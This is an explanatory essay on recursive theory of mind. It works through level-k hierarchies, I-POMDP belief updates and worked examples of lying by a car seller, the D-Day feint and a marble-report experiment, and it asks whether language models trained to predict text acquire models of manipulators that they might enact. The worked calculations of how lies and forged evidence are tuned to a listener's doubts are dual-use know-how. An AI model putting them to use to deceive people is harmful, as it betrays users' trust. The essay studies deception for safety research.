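# Recursive theory of mind in explaining strategic, deceptive and persuasive text

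## What a nested model of minds is, and why it bears on safety

Recursive theory of mind is reasoning about what people believe about each other's beliefs. People do it when they bargain, lie, persuade or compete, because the right words depend on what the other side already thinks. For example, a used-car seller might write to a customer, "Another buyer is coming at five." The message makes a true or false claim about an appointment, but it is also a move in a sale, and it can be interpreted at several levels of reasoning about what the seller and customer believe.

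If we consider only the seller's mind, the reading is that she believes a rival buyer is coming. If we include the customer's, the reading is that she believes he will believe a rival is coming and will hurry. There are three mental states if the seller believes that the customer believes that she really expects the rival. She is then relying on seeming sincere, and saying "at five" helps because an exact hour sounds like a real appointment. Ordinary suspicion can involve four mental states, as when a seller fears that the customer thinks she wants him to think there is a rival.

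### Order and level

Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to someone to explain or predict what they do. Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts in the world, and reasoning of order k+1 as reasoning that models someone's reasoning of order k. The order of a belief is the number of minds nested in it, counting a mind again each time it recurs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fourth-order question about a cake: "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?"

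Papers can differ by one in how they count the levels of a nested model. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, a psychology paper, gives the example of David thinking that Jack believes that Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table. It calls this second-order theory of mind because it doesn't count the thinker's own mind. An onlooker's description of the same thought would include three minds, and game theorists also count the thinker.

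An agent's level is its place in a hierarchy of reasoners, whereas order is a property of a belief. A level-0 agent does not model others, and a level-k agent models agents of lower levels. Each agent above level 0 predicts what the others will do and picks its best response, the choice that serves it best given that prediction. For example, a level-0 seller mentions a rival buyer only when there is one. A level-1 customer assumes all sellers are like that and hurries over. A level-2 seller expects such customers and mentions a rival whether or not there is one. A level-3 customer expects this and does not hurry.

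Writers disagree about level 0, the bottom of this ladder. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), a level-0 player by definition does not best respond, and in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, such a player follows some salient rule. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) starts from a level-0 agent that plans well but treats everyone else's actions as noise in the environment. Its level-1 agent holds beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, and so on up the levels. The honest level-0 seller may exist only as a belief that level-1 players hold, which is how *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) models level 0. Models also differ at higher levels. In the plain level-k model, each player assumes that all the others are exactly one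 level below, while the cognitive hierarchy model allows a mixture of all the lower levels (*Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability*).

In any hierarchy of nested models, an agent's depth of reasoning limits which other agents it can model. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* sets out a logic of lying in which, from an agent's point of view, agents of its own depth or greater do not exist. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note a practical consequence of this limit, that an agent can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

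Order and level often rise together, so people use one word for the other. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes agents with "k-th order" theory of mind, but k is a level here, because each agent assumes a partner one step simpler. The two can differ: someone who follows the cake through four minds has handled a fourth-order belief but has no level, because they have chosen nothing. They need not match in a game either. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* notes that when players guess at the mix of lower levels around them, beliefs about others' beliefs start to matter only at level 3. A level-1 player assumes everyone is level 0, so a level-2 player has no doubt about what level-1 players believe, but a level-3 player has to guess what level-2 players believe about the mix.

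### Strategic text and the systems that predict it

A text is strategic if its author chose the words for their effect on a reader with beliefs and interests of their own, whereas a weather station's log only reports. Strategic text can be true. A seller may really have an appointment at five but mention it only to hurry a customer along, while the same sentence in her diary would be a plain report. The words alone therefore don't show whether a text is strategic. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) treats language as a form of action, in which listeners infer the speaker's intention from the situation, convention and past experience, and it gives second-order beliefs a crucial part in communication.

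A predictor is a system trained to assign probabilities to text or statements, not to bring about outcomes. A language model in its first stage of training is a predictor. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It receives the seller's words but not her intention, which is a latent variable, meaning something unobserved that a model infers to explain what it observes.

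In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes the production of text as a chain. An author has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms a communicative intention $I$ from both, and turns that intention into an utterance $U$. A collection of text contains only the $U$s. The author's beliefs $B$ can include beliefs about the reader. A predictor that represents those beliefs has a nested model, meaning a model of an agent that contains the agent's own model of another agent.

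### A thesis in four steps

The case for expecting such models inside a system trained on human text runs as follows.

1. Authors of strategic text choose their words for the effect on a reader.
2. That effect depends on what the reader believes, including what the reader believes about the author.
3. A predictor that represents this will assign better probabilities to what authors write.
4. Training on human text rewards better probabilities, so it favours models of capable agents, some of them manipulative.

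One can get off at any of these steps.

The idea that authors aim at effects is close to the standard account of communication. Andreas, following the philosopher Paul Grice, describes a communicative intention as information that a speaker means to pass on so that others will act in ways that serve the speaker's desires. But Andreas concedes that some text has no such aim, and *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills* reports that negotiators and game players do not always think about the other side, even when it would help them. The seller may have copied her line from other people's adverts. I doubt anyone would deny that some text is strategic, but how much of it is, and how much thought went into it, are open to dispute.

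The second step depends on how deep the recursion goes. Sellers may think about customers but stop after a few levels. *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* reports that researchers who sort experimental subjects into levels rarely find anyone above level 3. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* suggests one reason why. In its simulated trades, an agent one level up deceives, a seller at the next level becomes sceptical, and an agent at the level after that has little room left for deception. The limit found in games may not be the same in conversation. Even if recursion is shallow, authors differ in depth, so a predictor of their text has to infer each author's level as another latent variable. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) makes a similar point about players, who have to estimate how sophisticated their opponent is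 once recursion is bounded.

A predictor with a good guess about the seller's intention can adjust its probabilities for her next message before she writes it. Suppose the customer answers, "Then sell it to him." If the rival exists, the seller may well reply "OK", but if he doesn't, something like "he's just cancelled, can you still come today?" becomes much more likely.

Andreas tested a much simpler version of the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both. He trained a small network on 10,000 ten-statement articles, each by a single author, with no labels for author type. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. So a network can learn to represent a latent author from next-word prediction alone. But these authors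 only list what they believe and address nobody, so the network models an author's beliefs without modeling what the author thinks about anyone else's mind.

The rival explanation is that surface patterns are enough to produce such text. Verbrugge describes a case from animal research. Birds that hide food behave as though they were keeping its location from onlookers, and many researchers read this as perspective-taking. But Elske van der Vaart built a "virtual bird" with a realistic memory and a stress reaction to being watched, and it performed much like the real birds in several experiments. Questions about nested beliefs can have similar shortcuts. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched the last move of the cake, and all know that the others watched, a reader can answer the fourth-order question by tracking that one event. For this reason, You and colleagues define a question's effective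 order as the number of distinct events a reader must track. They applied this measure to Hi-ToM, a test for language models whose questions range from "Where is the object?" to four nested beliefs, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions had an effective order of four. A model might likewise predict a seller's follow-up from thousands of similar exchanges, without representing the seller at all.

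The last question is whether training produces the abilities that would help a predictor. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than any of its writers had. Someone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a predictor that has seen only the product must factor it. Similarly, the seller knows whether anyone is coming, but the predictor has to work it out. One commenter objected that we can infer very little about what a real system will do from the ideal solution to its training objective. Another doubted that networks of any realistic size could predict that well. Both objections are reasonable here, because a third-order belief probably changes few words in a large body of text, so modelling it may improve prediction too little for the network to develop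 that ability in training.

There is some evidence that real models infer intentions. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, can detect whether the sender of a message wants recognition or an evaluation. This worked in six models, including versions that had not been further trained as assistants. The study is by one independent researcher and covers only what a sender wants, not beliefs about beliefs.

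### An object of prediction, or an ability

If the four steps hold, at least roughly, the predictor contains a usable model of someone who manipulates other people. The question is whether that model serves only to predict such a person, or whether the system, or a person using it, can also use the model to manipulate people. A fraud investigator can draft a convincing scam letter without being a fraudster, but a thief who gets hold of the draft can use it to defraud someone.

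*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) distinguishes between predicting a character and enacting it. A model may predict a character while staying separate from it, or it may enact the character, in which case its outputs are actions that influence its own later inputs. During training on raw text, a model's outputs never affect its later inputs. Later training usually shapes only the assistant's lines, and the paper hypothesizes that this moves a model towards enaction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes honestly predicting what agents do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes.

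Andreas's toy network blurs the line between predicting an author and imitating one. The network had no goals, but when he set its internal state to the average for one type of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time. The state that carried information about an author was therefore also enough to make the network write like one. Reproducing a list of beliefs is far simpler than manipulating someone, and an experimenter had to set the state. Still, prediction and imitation can evidently share mechanisms, so anyone arguing that a model is safe has to explain what keeps prediction from turning into imitation.

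The question is most pressing for the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a system that explains data and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. It is meant to understand deceptive agents well enough to predict them and block their dangerous actions, so the proposal depends on the system being able to model a manipulator well without starting to manipulate people itself.

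## How to compute with agents who model each other

One way to predict what a manipulator will write is to work out what she believes and wants. The interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP) is a method for doing this when beliefs are nested. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, call it the most general formulation of such reasoning. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi built it by taking a standard model of one agent planning alone and adding other agents' minds to what that agent is uncertain about.

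### One agent planning alone

The standard model is the POMDP, which describes an agent acting in a world it cannot see directly. A POMDP has a set of world states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a set of observations $\Omega$, and three functions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, the observation function $O$ gives the probability of each observation in a given state, and the reward function $R$ gives the agent's preferences.

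Since the agent can't see the state, it holds a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each state. After it takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, its new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state before the agent takes the observation into account, and the factor in front of it raises the probability of states that make the observation likely. The sign $\propto$ means that one then rescales the results to add up to 1. The belief summarises everything useful in the agent's history, so the agent can plan from it alone. The agent picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later reward, so it will sometimes give up immediate reward for information that it expects to increase later reward.

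The usual illustration is the tiger game. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger. Opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1, and the player hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, a player who is 90% sure where the tiger is has an expected payoff of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$ from opening the other door, the same as from listening. If the player is less sure than that, listening is better. One growl raises a player's certainty from 50% to 85%, and a second growl from the same side raises it to 97%.

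Suppose there is a second player, and the tiger moves to a random side whenever either player opens a door. A POMDP can represent the second player only as noise in the transition function. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give this player a 10% chance per turn of opening the left door, a 10% chance of opening the right door, and an 80% chance of listening. These probabilities stay the same however long the two play together and whatever the second player has heard. A car seller who modelled customers this way would assign each one a fixed probability of turning up, and would have no reason to choose her words carefully.

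### A state that includes another mind

The I-POMDP changes what counts as a state. For an agent $i$ facing another agent $j$, an interactive state is a pair: a state of the world and a model of $j$. The set of interactive states is

$$IS_i = S \times M_j,$$

where $M_j$ contains every model of $j$ that $i$ considers possible. Agent $i$'s belief is now a probability distribution over these pairs, so it can express thoughts such as "there is probably no rival buyer, and if there isn't, this seller is lying".

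A model of $j$ is anything that predicts $j$'s actions from what $j$ has observed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide models into two classes. A subintentional model attributes no beliefs or goals to $j$. It can give every action the same probability or treat $j$ as acting with fixed but unknown frequencies. Another example is "this seller mentions a rival in two adverts out of three". An intentional model attributes to $j$ a belief $b_j$ and a frame, which covers $j$'s available actions, senses and preferences. The belief and frame together are $j$'s type, written $\theta_j$. Given this type, $i$ predicts $j$'s action by solving $j$'s planning problem, assuming that $j$ acts rationally.

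The nesting comes from $j$'s belief, $b_j$. If $b_j$ covers only the world, $i$ is modeling $j$ as an agent that models nobody. If it also covers models of $i$, $i$ is thinking about what $j$ thinks about $i$. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the hierarchy from a level-0 agent, whose beliefs cover only the world. At each higher level $l$, a belief is a distribution over states of the world and models of the other agent from any level below $l$.

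Jha and colleagues use a simpler version in which an agent always models the other as exactly one level below itself. Level-k models make the same assumption, whereas cognitive hierarchy models allow the other agent to be at any lower level.

### Updating a belief about a belief

When something happens, $i$ has to revise its view of the world and also its view of what $j$ now thinks. The update does both at once:

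$$b_i'(s', \theta_j') \propto \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s, \theta_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid \theta_j)\; T(s' \mid s, a)\; O_i(o_i \mid s', a) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a)\; \tau(\theta_j, a_j, o_j, \theta_j').$$

Here $a$ is the pair of actions the two agents take. The term $\tau$ is 1 if an agent of type $\theta_j$ would become type $\theta_j'$ after doing $a_j$ and observing $o_j$, and 0 otherwise. The formula is easier to follow as three steps.

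1. Predict what $j$ did. For each type that $j$ might be, $i$ solves $j$'s planning problem, which gives $P(a_j \mid \theta_j)$.
2. Update the world. Given both actions, $T$ says how the state may have changed, and $O_i$ weighs each possibility by how well it fits what $i$ observed.
3. Update $j$'s mind. Agent $i$ doesn't know what $j$ observed, so it considers each observation $j$ could have made, and for each one works out what $j$ would now believe.

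The tiger game shows the steps at work. Suppose that $i$ has no idea where the tiger is and knows that $j$ has no idea either. In that position $j$'s best move is to listen, so $i$ predicts that $j$ listens. The tiger therefore stays where it is, and $i$, who has also listened, hears a growl on the left and becomes 85% sure that the tiger is there. But $j$ heard a growl as well, and it may have seemed to come from either side. So $i$ ends up with four possibilities:

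| Where the tiger is | $j$ now thinks it is on the left | $j$ now thinks it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

Adding up the first column, $i$ is 74.5% sure that $j$ also thinks the tiger is on the left.

This improves $i$'s predictions of what $j$ will do. In a three-move game where $i$ starts out knowing nothing about $j$'s beliefs, after one round of listening $i$ puts the chance that $j$ listens again at 97%, while the noise model stays at 80%. When a door creaks, the I-POMDP player also infers that $j$ has probably opened a door and the tiger has probably moved, so earlier growls no longer help locate the tiger.

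A little evidence suggests that the extra modelling also helps with people. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019), ten participants played a version of Twenty Questions in which an AI tried to find a secret word by asking how relevant other words were to it. One version of the AI treated the answers as coming from a fixed profile of relevance. The other assumed that the player had a model of the AI and was choosing answers to steer it. Players did noticeably better with the second version, and the difference was significant after 12 questions. The study was small and the game was cooperative, so it provides little evidence about modelling people who want to mislead.

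### Why the hierarchy stops, and what it costs

The definition of an interactive state doesn't limit the depth of nesting, so agent $i$ can model $j$ modelling $i$ modelling $j$, and so on without end. But an agent can't compute an infinitely nested belief in a finite number of steps and can only approach it by going deeper. Self-reference is also a problem, because a perfectly optimal agent would need a complete model of an opponent who has a complete model of it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

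Game theorists can sometimes avoid the regress by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. But a game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium doesn't specify how to respond to someone who departs from it. Both problems are serious for anyone modelling ordinary sellers and customers, who may never have settled into an equilibrium.

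Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead cut the hierarchy off at a chosen level $l$. A level-0 agent's problem is an ordinary POMDP. Its solution gives probabilities for that agent's actions, and with those probabilities a level-1 agent's problem can also be solved as a POMDP. The same step is repeated up to level $l$.

The computation required grows quickly with depth. If an agent considers up to $M$ models at each of $l$ levels, it must solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten candidate models, that is about a thousand POMDPs for three levels and a hundred thousand for five. Each POMDP is also hard to solve. With a finite number of moves, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it probably has no efficient general solution, and with an unlimited number, no algorithm can solve every case. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this complexity the main limitation of such models.

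*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation by replacing the other agent's planning problem with a nested Markov decision process, in which the state of the world is fully observable. The time needed to solve the nested problem then grows in proportion to the number of levels. But much deception depends on one side not seeing the state of the world, so this simplification loses the cases that matter most here.

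Jha and colleagues kept the full structure and trained neural networks to predict which hypotheses were worth checking. In their grid game, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks together, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her without knowing which two. To work out Bob's intention, an observer has to infer what Bob thinks Alice is doing. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations. With the network's predictions, the observer could check only six combinations and come close to the accuracy of checking all 90. The network predicted Alice's goal correctly only about 17% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, but planning then separated the good predictions from the bad. A network trained to predict Bob's intention directly did poorly.

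This weakens one argument against nested models in trained systems, that they require too much computation for a network. A rough guess about what each agent might be thinking, followed by a careful check of a few candidates, can handle much of the reasoning. But the game was tiny, and the researchers trained their networks on simulated players whose rules they had written themselves. Nobody has comparable simulations of the people who write text on the internet.

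### How words change minds

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent's actions in an I-POMDP directly change another agent's model. This "model non-manipulability" assumption excludes what they call "mind control", actions that rewrite another agent's beliefs, which an I-POMDP agent could in principle have. Agent $i$ can change what $j$ believes only by changing something that $j$ observes, after which $j$ updates in its own way. They also assume that agents can't observe each other's models.

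These assumptions help explain persuasion. The seller can choose what the customer reads, but she can't set his belief in a rival to 100%. The effect of what he reads depends on his model of her, which she has to guess, so the same sentence may convince one customer and put off another. The assumptions are less likely to hold for software, since one program may have access to another's memory.

The original I-POMDP had no messages. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) added them by treating a message as an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver. Unlike other actions, a message does not change the physical world and affects only the other agent's belief update. The receiver combines what they already believed about the world with how well informed the speaker is and how the speaker's messages relate to the speaker's beliefs. For example, a friend who tells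 you that it is cold outside may have set his weather app to the wrong city, or he may be a prankster.

The third item, sincerity, is the hardest to calculate. Gmytrasiewicz doesn't assume that speakers tell the truth. He assumes that they tend to send whatever message serves them best:

$$P(m_j, a_j \mid \theta_j) \propto \exp\left[\lambda\, U_{\theta_j}(m_j, a_j)\right].$$

$U$ is the speaker's expected utility from sending message $m_j$ and taking action $a_j$, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the better option. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the speaker almost always picks the best option. The utility depends on how the message will change the listener's beliefs, so calculating it requires the speaker's model of the listener. At level 0, the bottom of the hierarchy, words have only their literal meaning. A level-0 speaker announces its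 beliefs to no one in particular, and a level-0 listener blends what it hears into its own beliefs using a fixed weight. In *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023) later proposed a way for such an agent to learn from messages using Bayes' rule.

In a cooperative tiger game with poorer hearing (60% accuracy), Gmytrasiewicz shows that an honest message from a partner who has heard a growl is worth exactly as much as hearing another growl yourself. In his example, a player who exchanges messages is 94% sure of the tiger's position by the fifth time step, while a lone player who kept hearing the same growl would not be that sure until the eighth. If the player suspects that the partner has different interests, the same message could be meant to send them through the wrong door. Gmytrasiewicz says his framework can represent this case but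 leaves the analysis for later.

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, use the I-POMDP in the other direction, to infer what people are thinking from what they do and say. MuMA-ToM is a test with 900 questions about pairs of people in simulated homes. A level-1 agent's interactive state is $is_{i,1} = (s, b_{j,0}, g_j)$: the state of the world, the other person's belief about it, and the other person's goal. The agent, who has a goal $g_i$ of its own, then has one policy for actions, $\pi(a_i \mid is_{i,1}, g_i)$, and another for utterances, $\pi(u_i \mid is_{i,1}, g_i)$. An observer who wants to explain the agent's behaviour forms hypotheses $H$ with three parts: what the agent believes about the world, whether the agent wants to help or hinder, and what the agent takes the other person's goal to be. The probability of each hypothesis is

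$$P(H \mid \text{history}) \propto P(H)\prod_{t} \pi(a_i^t \mid \text{past}, H)\; \pi(u_i^t \mid \text{past}, H).$$

A remark counts as evidence just as a movement does. In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is, she sends him to the coffee table, and he finds it there. She may have been helping him, or trying to mislead him but wrong about where the beer was. Her words and the outcome fit both explanations, so the reader of the test has to be told what Mary wanted before being asked what she believed.

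Shi and colleagues greatly simplify the computation by asking a language model how likely the next action or remark would be, given the history and a hypothesis, instead of calculating what each person thinks about the other's beliefs. Their method also stops at two levels of reasoning. With GPT-4o supplying the probabilities, it answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o asked directly and an average of 93.5% for people. GPT-4o still scored only 53.2% when the researchers told it what the people in the videos had done, so trouble interpreting the videos doesn't explain the gap. These are 2024 models, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the comparison does show that the structure can improve a fixed model's results. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was much better at writing a lie for a given character than at recognising that a character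 was lying, and their method uses its ability to write lies to help recognise them.

### The seller's message in numbers

The car seller from the previous section wrote, "Another buyer is coming at five." Suppose that half of all sellers are honest and mention another buyer exactly when there is one, while the other half always claim to have one. Suppose also that 30% of the sellers in each group really do have another buyer.

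Before he reads the message, the customer has four possibilities to consider. The seller is honest with a rival (probability 0.15), honest without one (0.35), dishonest with a rival (0.15) or dishonest without one (0.35). The message rules out only an honest seller without a rival. The other three add up to 0.65, which is how often sellers make the claim. The customer's new belief is therefore

$$P(\text{rival} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{0.15 + 0.15}{0.65} \approx 0.46.$$

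A customer who thought all sellers were honest would put the probability at 1. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) estimates the effects of deception using a similar "naïve" listener, who assigns a probability just below 1 to anything the speaker asserts. The doubtful customer has still learned something about the rival, since his belief has risen from 0.30 to 0.46. But he has learned more about the seller, since his probability that she is dishonest has risen from 0.50 to 0.77.

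Whether the doubt matters depends on what the customer stands to lose. Suppose hurrying over would cost him £100 in lost work and losing the car to a rival would cost him £200. He should then hurry only if the probability of a rival is above 0.5. The trusting customer hurries and the doubtful one stays at work. With these figures, the doubtful customer would also hurry if fewer than about 43% of sellers were dishonest.

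A seller who expects this doubt needs to add something that is easier to produce when the rival is real, such as a screenshot of the rival's message. Suppose that every seller with a rival would send one, and that a fraction $q$ of dishonest sellers without a rival would forge one. A customer who sees the screenshot should then believe in the rival with probability

$$P(\text{rival} \mid \text{claim and screenshot}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.35\,q}.$$

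If 40% would forge it, the probability comes to 0.68, and the doubtful customer hurries. If all of them would, it falls back to 0.46 and the screenshot is worthless. Naming an hour is much weaker evidence, because anyone can make one up. It helps only with customers who think liars are usually vague. It is also somewhat risky, since a customer could wait across the road at five to see whether anyone turns up.

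The example assumes that dishonest sellers always claim there is a rival. In an I-POMDP, the seller would arrive at this behaviour by solving a planning problem. She wants a quick sale and can't see what kind of customer she has. Suppose she thinks that 60% of customers are trusting and 40% are doubtful, and that a quick sale is worth an extra £50 to her. The bare claim convinces the trusting customers and costs her nothing, so she makes it whether or not there is a rival. A screenshot that also convinces the doubtful ones would raise her chance of a quick sale by 40 percentage points. That increase is worth £20 to her, so she would forge a screenshot if doing so cost her less than that.

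Using the levels from the previous section, each step explains something different about the exchange:

| Level | Who | Their model of the other side | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seller | None | Why she mentions a rival when there is one |
| 1 | Customer | Sellers report what is true | Why he hurries over |
| 2 | Seller | Customers believe what they read | Why the claim appears in 65% of messages when only 30% of sellers have a rival |
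| 3 | Customer | Some sellers are honest and some claim a rival regardless | Why he puts the probability at 0.46 and might reply, "Then sell it to him" |
| 4 | Seller | Some customers doubt bare claims | Why she says "at five" or sends a screenshot |
| 5 | Customer | Some sellers forge evidence | Why he asks to speak to the rival |

(If the hierarchy starts from a level-0 customer who takes messages literally, as Gmytrasiewicz's does, the lying seller is at level 1 and the numbers after her also drop by one.)

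The same arithmetic shows how allowing for lies could improve a prediction. Suppose the customer replies, "Then sell it to him," and that a seller with no rival buyer would answer "he's just cancelled, can you still come today?" 60% of the time, while a seller with a real one would do so 10% of the time. A predictor that took the original claim literally would give this answer a probability of 0.10. One that allowed for lying would give it $0.54 \times 0.6 + 0.46 \times 0.1 \approx 0.37$. If the seller then gave that answer, the second predictor could use Shi and colleagues' formula to raise its probability that there was never a rival buyer from 0.54 to 0.875.

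The improvement comes from modelling a seller who lies to a trusting customer, which takes only level 2. Levels 4 and 5 matter for fewer details, such as the exact hour or the screenshot. A predictor could also produce the 0.37 by counting similar exchanges, but counting would work less well for a situation that was rare in its data. There the predictor would have to infer what the seller would try next from her aims and her view of the customer.

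## The case that negotiation, deception and persuasion need nested models

The car seller calculation was based on the assumption that people choose and interpret messages by modelling each other. The best evidence that they do comes from games small enough to work out what each kind of player would do. If a nested model predicts people's choices in these games and simpler models don't, that is a reason to prefer it. Simulations are weaker evidence because they show only that agents with nested models would behave in a familiar way.

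The idea is older than these games, since Paul Grice analysed meaning itself in terms of intentions about a hearer's beliefs. He held that a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. Suppose the seller leaves a rival's business card on the dashboard for the customer to notice. She wants him to believe in the rival but doesn't want him to see that she wants this, so she hasn't told him anything. If she says that another buyer is coming, she does want him to see that she is telling him. Even an honest statement therefore involves a belief about a belief. But Grice was analysing what meaning is, and speakers may not work through these steps in their heads.

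### Lying about what one will do

The Allies feinted at Calais before attacking Normandy on D-Day. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from this example and asks how lying about one's intentions can work when sending the message doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff. If both sides are fully rational and know it, the Germans should ignore any Allied message, because the Allies would never send one that helped the Germans. Crawford answers that lying can work because some players are less than fully rational, and rational players take this into account.

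*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, a set of Crawford's lecture slides, gives payoffs for the game. These are the Allies' payoffs, and the Germans' are the same numbers with the signs reversed:

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

An undefended Calais is worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy because it is closer to England. Without messages, both sides choose partly at random in equilibrium. The Allies attack Calais 40% of the time, the Germans defend it 60% of the time, and the Allies' average payoff is 0.2.

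Now suppose a fraction $t$ of German commanders are credulous and defend whatever place the Allies seem to be heading for, while the rest ignore the feint and defend Calais, where a mistake would do them more harm. If the Allies feint at Calais and attack Normandy, they get 1 against either kind of commander. If they feint at Normandy and attack Calais, they get 2 against the credulous and lose 1 against the others, an average of $2t - (1-t) = 3t - 1$. This is more than 1 only if $t$ is above two thirds. Otherwise, the Allies should attack Normandy, as they actually did, even though Calais was the bigger prize.

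This calculation is much simpler than Crawford's model, which has rational and boundedly rational players. In some of its main cases, the rational players exploit the boundedly rational ones but are not fooled. The suspicious commanders here lose, but the message hasn't misled them either. Defending Calais is their best choice whenever they put the chance of an attack there above 40%.

The model explains how a lie that takes no resources to tell can succeed among people who all know that lying is possible, which the standard theory of fully rational enemies cannot explain. But a single battle is weak evidence about how anyone reasons, because a general who followed the rule "feint at the obvious target" would have made the same choice without thinking about what the Germans believed.

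### How people design lies and catch them

Experiments can vary what each side knows and stands to gain. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) had students play a lying game with marbles. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The receiver sees the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or rejects it as a lie.

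In one condition, if the receiver accepts the sender's report $k^*$, the sender gets $k^*$ points and the receiver gets $10 - k^*$. If the receiver catches a lie, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, the sender still gets her points and the receiver is penalized 5 points.

These payoffs determine what a rational receiver should do. If $p$ is the probability that the report is a lie, rejecting it is better than accepting it when

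$$5p + (1-p)(5 - k^*) > 10 - k^*, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{5}{k^*}.$$

A receiver should reject a report of 10 if it is more likely than not to be a lie. To reject a report of 7, the receiver needs to be 71% sure that it is a lie. To estimate how likely a lie is, the receiver has to consider how likely each draw is and what a sender would report after it.

If the receiver rejects the sender's report with probability $r$, a lie earns the sender $(1-r)k^* - 5r$ on average. If she thinks $r$ is the same for every report, her best lie is always the biggest one, 10. She has a reason to tell a smaller lie only if she thinks receivers are more suspicious of large numbers.

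Each player's calculation therefore depends on the other's, which can make the reasoning circular when the players are opponents. Oey and colleagues avoid this by using the cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes a mixture of opponents who reason to different depths.

They compared this model with three simpler accounts of lying. In the first, everyone dislikes big lies and so adds a little to the truth. In the second, some people never lie, and the others add a little to the truth. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* gives independent support for such differences, noting that some people tell the truth whatever the payoff and others lie whatever happens. In the third, the sender thinks receivers guess at random. None of the three predicts that the size of a lie will depend on the mix of marbles in the box.

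In the first experiment, 212 people each played 100 rounds, switching roles every round. They believed they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer. The researchers varied the share of red marbles in the box and whether the sender profited from red or blue. The average lie, estimated for a sender who had really drawn five red marbles, was as follows:

| Red marbles in the box | Sender profits from red | Sender profits from blue |
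|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 |

People reported bigger numbers when bigger numbers were more plausible, as the nested model predicts. They also lied more often when the truth was worse for them. The average at 20% red is below five, which is odd because a sender who profits from red can't gain by reporting fewer than she drew. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including mistakes, which may have pulled the average down.

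Receivers took motives into account too. With equal numbers of red and blue in the box, a receiver who ignored motives should be most likely to believe a report of five. People were most likely to accept a report of 3.6 when the sender profited from red, and 6.6 when the sender profited from blue.

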